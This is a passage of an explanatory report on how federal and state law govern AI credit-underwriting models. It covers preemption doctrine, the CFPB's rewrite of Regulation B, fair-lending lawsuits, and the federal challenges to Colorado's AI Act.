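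The proposal has not become law. On 15 September 2026, the Senate voted on whether to take up the CLARITY Act. The motion failed 49 to 50, well short of the 60 votes needed, according to EconoTimes' *Lummis Says CLARITY Act Would Address Crypto Market Abuse After Senate Setback* (2026). The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Coalition Urges Senate Not to Let Companies Waive Financial Regulations for AI* (2026) appeared the same day. Because the bill is mostly about cryptocurrency, the result is weak evidence of how senators view the labs. The bill was still pending in November, and supporters were still arguing for it.

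### What regulators and borrowers have gained

Most of the evidence in favour of sandboxes concerns the companies. The FCA reported in a 2017 review of its own programme that about 90% of the firms in its first group had moved towards a wider launch after testing. Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues found in *Inside the Regulatory Sandbox* (2020) that firms in the same programme raised about 15% more capital in the two years after entering than comparable firms did. Investors may have learned from the tests that these were good businesses, or they may have valued the regulator's apparent approval, which the CFPB complained about in Upstart's case. Neither study shows whether customers were better off.

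Through the Upstart letters, the CFPB received five years of regular reports on a working machine-learning credit model, information it might otherwise have had to demand through an examination or investigation. But the CFPB published few results, and those depended on a benchmark Upstart had built. The most detailed public findings about the model came from Relman Colfax's monitoring, which Upstart accepted without getting protection from enforcement in exchange.

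A regulator could learn much more by deciding before a test how to judge the result. It could require the lender to assign applicants at random to the old model or the new one, and to report approvals, prices and defaults for each group. Even then, limits on the number of consumers, which are meant to protect them, would make some differences hard to detect. If each model approved 5,000 loans and about 8% of borrowers defaulted, the test would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference in default rates only if it was about 1.5 percentage points or more. For a minority group that made up a tenth of the borrowers, the difference would have to be nearly five points. A test with Arizona's normal limit of 10,000 consumers would include fewer loans than this, because some of those consumers would be refused.

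Another difficulty is that a one-year agreement ends before most defaults on three-year loans have happened, so officials might have to decide from early missed payments whether to extend or end a test. They could require the lender to keep reporting on those loans after the test ends.

In a supervised test, a regulator could also offer a lender some protection from enforcement in return for approving a random sample of people whom both models would refuse, despite the expected losses. The lender could agree not to report those borrowers' defaults to credit bureaus. The regulator would get evidence of how often each model turns away people who would have repaid, which none of the CFPB's letters produced.

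## Disputes between federal and state regulators

A federal regulator's agreement to such a test would bind only that regulator. Colorado could still apply its own laws to the applicants, unless federal law preempted (displaced) them. Whether it did would depend on the kind of bank making the loan and on the particular state law. Since 2025, federal agencies have cut back their own rules on credit discrimination and have tried to limit what states may require of AI.

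### When federal law displaces state law

The National Bank Act of 1864 gives national banks the power to lend, and the Supreme Court has long held that states may not obstruct that power. Under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, federal law preempts a state consumer financial law only if the state law discriminates against national banks, "prevents or significantly interferes with" their powers, or is displaced by another federal statute. The OCC can find such interference only case by case, and courts give each finding as much weight as the agency's reasoning deserves.

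The Supreme Court explained how to apply the "significantly interferes" standard in *Cantero v. Bank of America* (2024). New York requires banks to pay at least 2% interest on mortgage escrow accounts, which hold borrowers' money for taxes and insurance. An appeals court had ruled that federal law preempted this requirement because the requirement exerted control over a banking power. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected that reasoning, under which hardly any state banking law could apply to a national bank. Lower courts must instead judge how much a law interferes in practice by comparing it with the laws in earlier cases.

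Two of those cases illustrate the limits on state regulation of national banks. In 1954 the Court held that New York could not stop national banks from using the word "savings" in advertisements, even though the state let them accept savings deposits. In 1944 it let Kentucky require banks to turn over abandoned accounts to the state. The Court has never decided where a state law on credit models would fall between these two.

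The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) leaves states more room to regulate. State laws on credit discrimination remain in force unless they are inconsistent with the Act, and the CFPB may not declare a state law inconsistent if that law gives applicants greater protection. A state can therefore forbid disparate impact in lending even if ECOA does not.

The Fair Credit Reporting Act bars states from imposing requirements on certain subjects that it already regulates, including the duties of a firm that refuses someone because of a credit report. In October 2025 the CFPB adopted a broad reading of the Act's preemption provisions. A lender could argue that these provisions override the disclosures Colorado requires after a refusal. The argument is weaker against Colorado's right to human review, because the federal Act covers notices and disputed records, not whether a lender must reconsider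 a decision.

### The Colorado loan with a national bank

If the partner bank has a national charter, it could argue that Colorado's review right interferes with its power to decide whom to lend to. The reviewer must have authority to override the model, so the state in effect dictates how the bank organises its underwriting. A long-standing OCC regulation also lists kinds of state law that do not limit national banks' non-mortgage lending, including laws on the use of credit reports and on credit disclosures. But the OCC wrote most of that list before Dodd-Frank required it to examine laws one at a time, and *Cantero* makes broad categories harder to defend.

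Colorado could reply that the bank keeps its model and its 12% cut-off, and that the reviewer may confirm the refusal. If the bank refuses 10,000 Coloradans a year and 4% of them ask for a review, the 400 reviews would cost $12,000 at $30 each. Having an officer approve every refusal would cost $300,000, and an order to lend to people above the cut-off would be even more intrusive. The right to a review also applies only as far as is commercially reasonable. The right looks more like Kentucky's law on abandoned deposits than New York's advertising ban, although a court might give more weight to the bank's freedom to design its own process than to the cost.

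The charter also limits the state's power to demand records. In *Cuomo v. Clearing House Association* (2009), New York's attorney general had asked national banks for lending data to check whether they were breaking the state's fair-lending law. The Supreme Court held that a state may sue a national bank to enforce a law that still applies to it, but may not inspect the bank or demand its records on the attorney general's own authority. Colorado's attorney general might therefore need enough evidence to file a lawsuit before seeing the bank's validation report. This is a serious obstacle because most of the evidence that a credit model is faulty is in those records.

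The bank's protection from state law does not extend to the platform. Under Dodd-Frank, state law applies to a national bank's agents, subsidiaries and affiliates as it would to any other firm, unless they are national banks themselves. Colorado could therefore enforce its rules for developers against the platform even if the bank were exempt from the review right. If the platform obtained its own national charter, as Upstart has applied to do, and made the loans itself, it could claim the same protection.

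### The same loan with a state-chartered bank

A Utah-chartered bank that lends to the same person has a much weaker claim than a national bank to be exempt from Colorado law. No federal statute gives it a general power that Colorado must respect. If it had a branch in Colorado, federal law would protect that branch much as it protects a national bank's, but a bank that lends through an online platform may have no branch there. Without one, the bank would have to provide the review, and the attorney general could usually demand documents before deciding whether to sue.

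The main federal protection for state banks has, since 1980, let them charge out-of-state borrowers the interest rates their home state allows, as national banks can. Congress let states opt out of this rule for state banks, and Colorado's opt-out took effect in July 2024. In November 2025 a panel of the federal appeals court for the region ruled that the opt-out covers loans that out-of-state banks make to Coloradans.

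That dispute over interest rates can change which applicants a model approves. In the earlier calculation, earnings of $900 and a loss of $6,600 gave a break-even risk of 12%. If a Colorado rate cap reduced the earnings to $700, the break-even risk would fall to 700 / 7,300, or 9.6%. The Utah bank would have to refuse some applicants whom a national bank using the same model could still accept at a profit.

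| | National bank | Utah-chartered bank |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado's review right | Applies unless a court finds significant interference | Applies |
| Colorado's limits on interest | Do not apply | May apply because of the opt-out |
| Attorney general's access to records | Through a lawsuit | Usually before any lawsuit |
| State law on the platform | Applies | Applies |

States can also enforce federal law. Dodd-Frank lets an attorney general sue a state-chartered bank or a platform for violating federal consumer financial law without the CFPB's approval. An attorney general can use this power against a national bank only to enforce the CFPB's regulations. A state that relies on a regulation must use the version in force, which matters more now that the CFPB has rewritten Regulation B.

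### The OCC's push for broader preemption

The OCC has used escrow accounts to argue for a broad reading of *Cantero*. In December 2025 it proposed a finding that federal law preempts New York's requirement that banks pay interest on these accounts, along with equivalent laws in other states, and took comments until late January 2026. The OCC reasons that a bank's power to offer an account includes the freedom to set its terms.

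The escrow dispute matters for its legal doctrine, though it has no direct effect on credit models because no applicant's estimated risk depends on it. If courts accept that paying 2% interest significantly interferes with a bank's powers, banks will argue that paying for human reviewers does too. The burdens differ because interest changes a product's price, while review changes only how the bank decides. However, a court that treated any loss of flexibility as significant might ignore that difference.

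An Illinois law restricts the fees that banks may collect on the tax and tip portions of card payments and limits what firms may do with the transaction data. In a preliminary ruling in December 2024, a federal judge found that the National Bank Act probably preempted both parts of the law for national banks. A state that barred lenders from using card purchases in credit models would face a similar argument. Colorado avoided that argument by regulating what happens after a lender refuses credit and leaving the choice of data to the lender.

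### The CFPB's removal of disparate impact

The CFPB's new version of Regulation B does not preempt state law, but it has widened the gap between state and federal law. It removed the "effects test", the part of the regulation that allowed disparate-impact claims. The CFPB published the rule on 22 April 2026, and it took effect on 21 July, according to *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026), a report by GAO, Congress's auditor.

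According to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*, this was the first time in nearly 50 years that the regulator had interpreted ECOA as not authorising such claims. The law firm adds that the CFPB received roughly 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and adopted the rule as proposed. The number has little legal weight by itself because an agency has to answer the important objections but does not have to follow the majority. The challengers therefore need to show that the CFPB's answers were poor.

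#### The legal argument on each side

The CFPB calls its interpretation of ECOA the "best reading of the statute", as quoted in Steptoe's *CFPB Finalizes Rule Narrowing Fair Lending Regulations*. ECOA forbids discrimination "on the basis of" race, sex and the other protected characteristics. KPMG's *CFPB Final Rules Regulation B Section 1071 and Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) summarises the argument that those words do not refer to an action's effects. On this reading, a bank that uses type of college because it predicts default is not acting on the basis of race, even if the variable excludes more Black applicants than white ones.

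The agency also had to explain why two Supreme Court decisions, discussed in Financial Services Perspectives (2026), a law firm's blog, did not apply to ECOA. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Court held that an employer's diploma and test requirements could violate employment law because of their effects alone. In *Inclusive Communities* (2015), it allowed similar claims under the Fair Housing Act. Unlike ECOA, both statutes contain wording about results. The Fair Housing Act, for example, makes it illegal to "otherwise make unavailable" a home because of race.

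Supporters of the effects test have a good historical reply. Congress added race to ECOA in 1976, five years after *Griggs*, and a Senate committee report on the bill cited that decision as a guide to applying the law to judgements of creditworthiness. The Federal Reserve, which wrote Regulation B at the time, included the effects test in it. Congress later amended ECOA several times without changing the test. Supporters infer that lawmakers knew how regulators interpreted the Act and accepted that interpretation. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* also stresses that ECOA is a civil-rights law passed to remedy discrimination, which supports reading it broadly.

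The CFPB has the better argument from the text, and the current Supreme Court tends to prefer text to committee reports. But the historical argument is strong enough that a lower court could accept it. The challengers could also win more easily if they showed that the CFPB explained the change badly, because a judge could then set the rule aside without deciding what ECOA means.

There is some support for the complaint that the CFPB lacked evidence for its fair-lending rule. GAO reports that the agency expected the rule to lower compliance costs but had no data to quantify the savings. The CFPB acknowledged that some consumers might face weaker legal protection or greater barriers to credit, while others might benefit from lower prices. American Banker's *CFPB sued over new rule that would weaken fair-lending laws* quotes a critic who said that none of the comments had led the agency to adjust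 its analysis of costs and benefits or to gather more data. An agency can sometimes act without figures, especially if it believes the statute leaves it no choice, so the CFPB's argument from the statute's text also serves as a defence against this complaint.

#### The lawsuits

Two nonprofits, the National Fair Housing Alliance and Rise Economy, sued in the District of Columbia on 27 May with two companies, BLDS and SolasAI. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Advocacy groups and private companies file lawsuit against revised ECOA rule* (2026) describes BLDS as a provider of statistical and economic analysis to financial institutions and others, and SolasAI as a software developer. Companies are unusual plaintiffs in a civil-rights case, but lenders hire such firms to check their compliance with fair-lending law, and some lenders may stop if federal law no longer gives them a reason to.

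The plaintiffs say the CFPB exceeded its authority, acted arbitrarily and skipped required procedures. Orrick's *Fair lending groups sue CFPB over Reg B final rule* (2026) reports that they also claim the rule is invalid because of the acting director's appointment. If a court accepted only that claim, a properly appointed director could issue the same rule again.

Consumer Finance Monitor notes that the plaintiffs never asked for a preliminary injunction, so the revised regulation took effect while the case continued. Judge Beryl Howell will decide the case mainly on the CFPB's rulemaking record. She set deadlines for written arguments from 29 September 2026 to 12 January 2027, so a decision before mid-January is unlikely. The losing side will probably appeal, and the case may reach the Supreme Court. Opponents have also challenged the rule in federal court in Massachusetts, where appeals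 go to a different circuit.

A loss in the Supreme Court would leave the challengers worse off than they are now, because a future CFPB could restore the effects test only if the question stayed open. If the Court ruled that ECOA excludes the test, Congress would have to amend the Act to restore it.

### Whether lenders still have a reason to test

Under the old Regulation B, lenders tested their models for group differences partly because an examiner or a plaintiff might do so later. In July 2025, the OCC told its examiners to stop looking for disparate impact, and the CFPB's rule then removed the basis for disparate-impact claims under Regulation B. A national bank that makes only unsecured personal loans has therefore lost most of its reason under federal law to search for a less discriminatory alternative.

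The rule does not affect mortgages in the same way. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's final rule recalibrates fair lending enforcement* (2026) points out that the Fair Housing Act is unchanged and still covers disparate impact. A bank that offers both home loans and personal loans still needs the staff and software to test its home loans for disparate impact, so testing its personal loans too may add little to its costs. The article also argues that the old framework exposed lenders to scrutiny without intentional discrimination or a clearly defined violation. The dispute between Upstart and its monitor showed that lenders lacked an agreed standard, but regulators could have set one.

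The CFPB's new rule also gives lenders a reason not to test their models for proxies, because a lender is still liable if it deliberately uses a neutral variable as a proxy for a protected trait. If a boosted model combines an applicant's district and account type into a proxy for race, a lender that never tested the model can say that nobody intended the result. A court might conclude that the result was intended if the lender's staff had found the pattern and kept the model.

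Federal law does little to keep a lender's tests of its own model confidential. ECOA creates a privilege for some self-tests, but Regulation B limits it to tests that generate new information, such as sending in mock applicants. The privilege does not cover an analysis of existing loan files, which is how a lender normally checks a model. A state attorney general or a private plaintiff could therefore obtain the results of that analysis.

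A lender might still test because the rule could change again. Applicants generally have five years to sue under ECOA, so someone refused in December 2026 could bring a claim in 2031, when a different regulation may be in force. But the Act's safe harbour protects a lender that followed the CFPB's regulation in good faith, even if a court later strikes it down. This gives lenders less reason to prepare for a reversal, but it does not protect them from claims under state law.

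Whether state law alone gives a lender enough reason to run the tests depends on where it operates. If annual tests cost $150,000 and the likely penalty is a settlement of $2.5 million, the amount Earnest paid in Massachusetts, the tests pay for themselves if they lower the yearly chance of such a settlement by six percentage points. A lender with thousands of borrowers in states with active attorneys general might expect a reduction that large, but one that lends only in states with no law on disparate impact would not. This calculation leaves out any creditworthy applicants the tests would bring in and the damage to a lender's reputation if a journalist found a disparity before the lender did.

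### State laws that still cover disparate impact

KPMG notes that the federal rule leaves state disparate-impact laws unchanged. These state laws vary in how clearly they apply to a loan like the Colorado one.

New Jersey has some of the most detailed provisions. In December 2025, its civil-rights agency adopted rules under the state's Law Against Discrimination that define disparate impact and apply it to lending as well as to jobs and housing. The rules also explicitly cover automated decision tools. A lender could not defend a gap in approval rates between groups merely by pointing out that an algorithm chose the weights.

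In 2024, the Massachusetts attorney general advised companies that state anti-discrimination law applies to algorithms that produce discriminatory results. The office has since acted on that view in a lending case, though it also relied on a federal law, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA).

California protects mortgage applicants from discrimination more strongly than applicants for personal loans. Its fair-housing law covers practices with a discriminatory effect, including in home lending, while its general civil-rights statute, the Unruh Act, usually requires proof of intent. If the Colorado applicant lived in Sacramento and wanted $10,000 for a car repair, a claim based only on the model's effect on a group could fail, whereas a similar claim about a mortgage might succeed.

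States with strict rules can influence lending elsewhere. A platform that uses one model for all its partners would find it expensive to maintain a separate version for New Jersey, so a change it makes to satisfy that state may also alter its estimates for applicants in Colorado. But the platform could keep the model and use a different cut-off in each state, or stop lending where the legal risk is high. If it stopped lending in a state, some of the people the law is meant to help would get fewer offers.

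### The campaign against Colorado's AI law

In December 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. The National Law Review notes that the order singled out Colorado's 2024 law as an example of excessive state regulation. That law would have required firms to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination.

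Only the Constitution, a federal statute or a regulation that a statute authorises can preempt state law, so an executive order cannot. The administration therefore needed a court, an agency with the right powers or Congress to act, and it has sought action from all three.

#### xAI's lawsuit and the Justice Department

xAI, which develops the Grok chatbot, sued Colorado's attorney general, Philip Weiser, on 9 April 2026. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* lists six constitutional claims, based on free speech, interstate commerce, due process and equal protection. According to Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026), two of these claims were that the 2024 law was too vague and that it forced the company to produce outputs that matched the state's views.

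The Justice Department moved to join xAI's challenge to Colorado's AI law on 24 April. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) reports that this was the department's first intervention in a challenge to a state's AI regulations. The department argued that the law violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection in two ways. The law required companies to prevent unintentional disparate impact by race and sex, which the department says pushes them to treat people differently by race and sex. It also exempted some discrimination meant to advance diversity.

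The argument about unintentional impact could affect laws outside Colorado. If a state may not require firms to avoid disparate impact, New Jersey's rules for lenders would be vulnerable, and parts of the Fair Housing Act might be too. Some conservative judges have long seen a tension between equal protection and disparate-impact law. But a duty to watch for unequal results does not by itself classify anyone by race, and a lender can often meet it by dropping a variable that predicts little. In *Inclusive Communities*, the Supreme Court accepted disparate-impact claims but warned against numerical quotas, which suggests that whether a law survives depends on its details.

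#### How far the stay reaches

Weiser, xAI and the Justice Department agreed to pause the case while legislators reconsidered the law. Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung approved the agreement on 27 April. The U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado's *Minute Order* (2026) bars the attorney general from starting enforcement or an investigation for violations that occur up to 14 days after the judge rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction. The order covers the 2024 law and any replacement enacted in the same legislative session, so it includes Senate Bill 26-189. It is not limited to violations by xAI, so it also protects banks.

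Under the order, conduct during the pause stays protected after the pause ends. For the refusal of 4 January 2027 in the earlier example, the bank must send its disclosures by 3 February and finish a review by 27 March. If the judge ruled on 1 March, the pause would end on 15 March. The attorney general could not pursue the bank for failing to send the disclosures, but could pursue it for failing to finish the review unless the judge had blocked the law.

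Chung gave xAI until 28 days after the final adoption of Colorado's rules to request the injunction. The deadline is 17 December 2026 if the adoption on 19 November counts, and later if the period starts only when the rules become final. Either way, the Act can take effect on 1 January with nobody able to enforce it for a time, because private individuals cannot sue under it.

Chung approved the pause by consent without considering the merits, so it is no sign that xAI will win. Colorado has also removed much of what xAI objected to. According to the National Law Review, many of the claims are moot because the new Act has no separate duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. The duty to have a person reconsider a refusal does not require lenders to consider race. xAI could still object to the required notices as compelled speech, but courts usually allow governments to require businesses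 to disclose plain facts about their services, such as the use of an automated system.

The liability provisions of Colorado's AI Act are probably the most open to challenge. Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026) explains that, under the Act, existing state anti-discrimination law applies to automated decisions and courts divide fault between the system's developer and the firm that uses it. If a court awarded $100,000 and found the developer 70% responsible and the bank using the system 30% responsible, the developer would owe $70,000 and the bank $30,000. Neither could use a contract to shift liability for its own discrimination to the other. The developer would owe nothing if the bank had used a personal-loan model for mortgage decisions without the developer's approval.

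Law360's *What To Know About Colo. AG-Elect Jena Griswold* reports that Griswold, Colorado's secretary of state, won the November election for attorney general. She will inherit the case. Weiser's department had promised to focus on egregious violations at first, but Crenshaw notes that this promise does not bind later enforcement decisions. Lenders cannot assume that the lenient approach will continue under Griswold.

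#### The FTC's theory

On 1 July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) proposed a policy statement on the "suppression of accuracy" in AI systems and invited comments until the end of the month. According to Arnold & Porter, the FTC argued that state liability rules pressure developers to alter their models' outputs. Altered outputs could mislead users and so violate section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair and deceptive practices. Federal law might preempt a state law that pushed firms towards such a violation.

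The FTC's main example was Colorado's 2024 law, which the state had already repealed (Sequeira, 2026, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*). The agency acknowledged Colorado's new Act but wrote that it "poses many of the same concerns".

This theory fits consumer lending poorly. Section 5 does not give the FTC authority over banks, so the statement could apply to the platform but not to its partner bank. A policy statement also lacks the force of law, and the FTC Act has no general provision preempting state consumer protection law. The agency would have to convince a court that the state law actually conflicts with the FTC Act.

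Such a conflict is possible in principle. If the platform lowered the Colorado applicant's estimate from 14% to 11% only to narrow a gap between groups, and told the bank that 11% was its most accurate figure, it would mislead the bank. The platform could avoid this by telling the bank about the adjustment, or the bank could leave the estimates unchanged and change its cut-off instead. Human review raises no such problem, because a reviewer who removes a late payment that never happened makes the estimate more accurate, which is the FTC's stated aim.

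Arnold & Porter advises developers to be able to show that they changed a model's outputs for disclosed, legitimate reasons. This advice is sensible whichever regulator prevails, because a state investigating discrimination and the FTC investigating deception would ask for many of the same records.

### What Congress has done

Congress has not passed a law that preempts state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on them from a budget bill. In March 2026 the administration published a legislative framework, which Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law* treats as part of the same policy as the executive order. In spring 2026, Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* noted that efforts to pass a preemption law had not succeeded.

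A federal statute could settle much of the argument, but Congress would have to decide how to treat ordinary credit models. Colorado's Act covers points scorecards as well as machine-learning models. If Congress displaced only state laws on "artificial intelligence" and defined the term narrowly, an applicant could keep the right to a human review if the lender used a points scorecard to refuse them, but would lose it if the lender used a boosted-tree model. Lenders would then have a legal reason to prefer the model that is harder to interpret.
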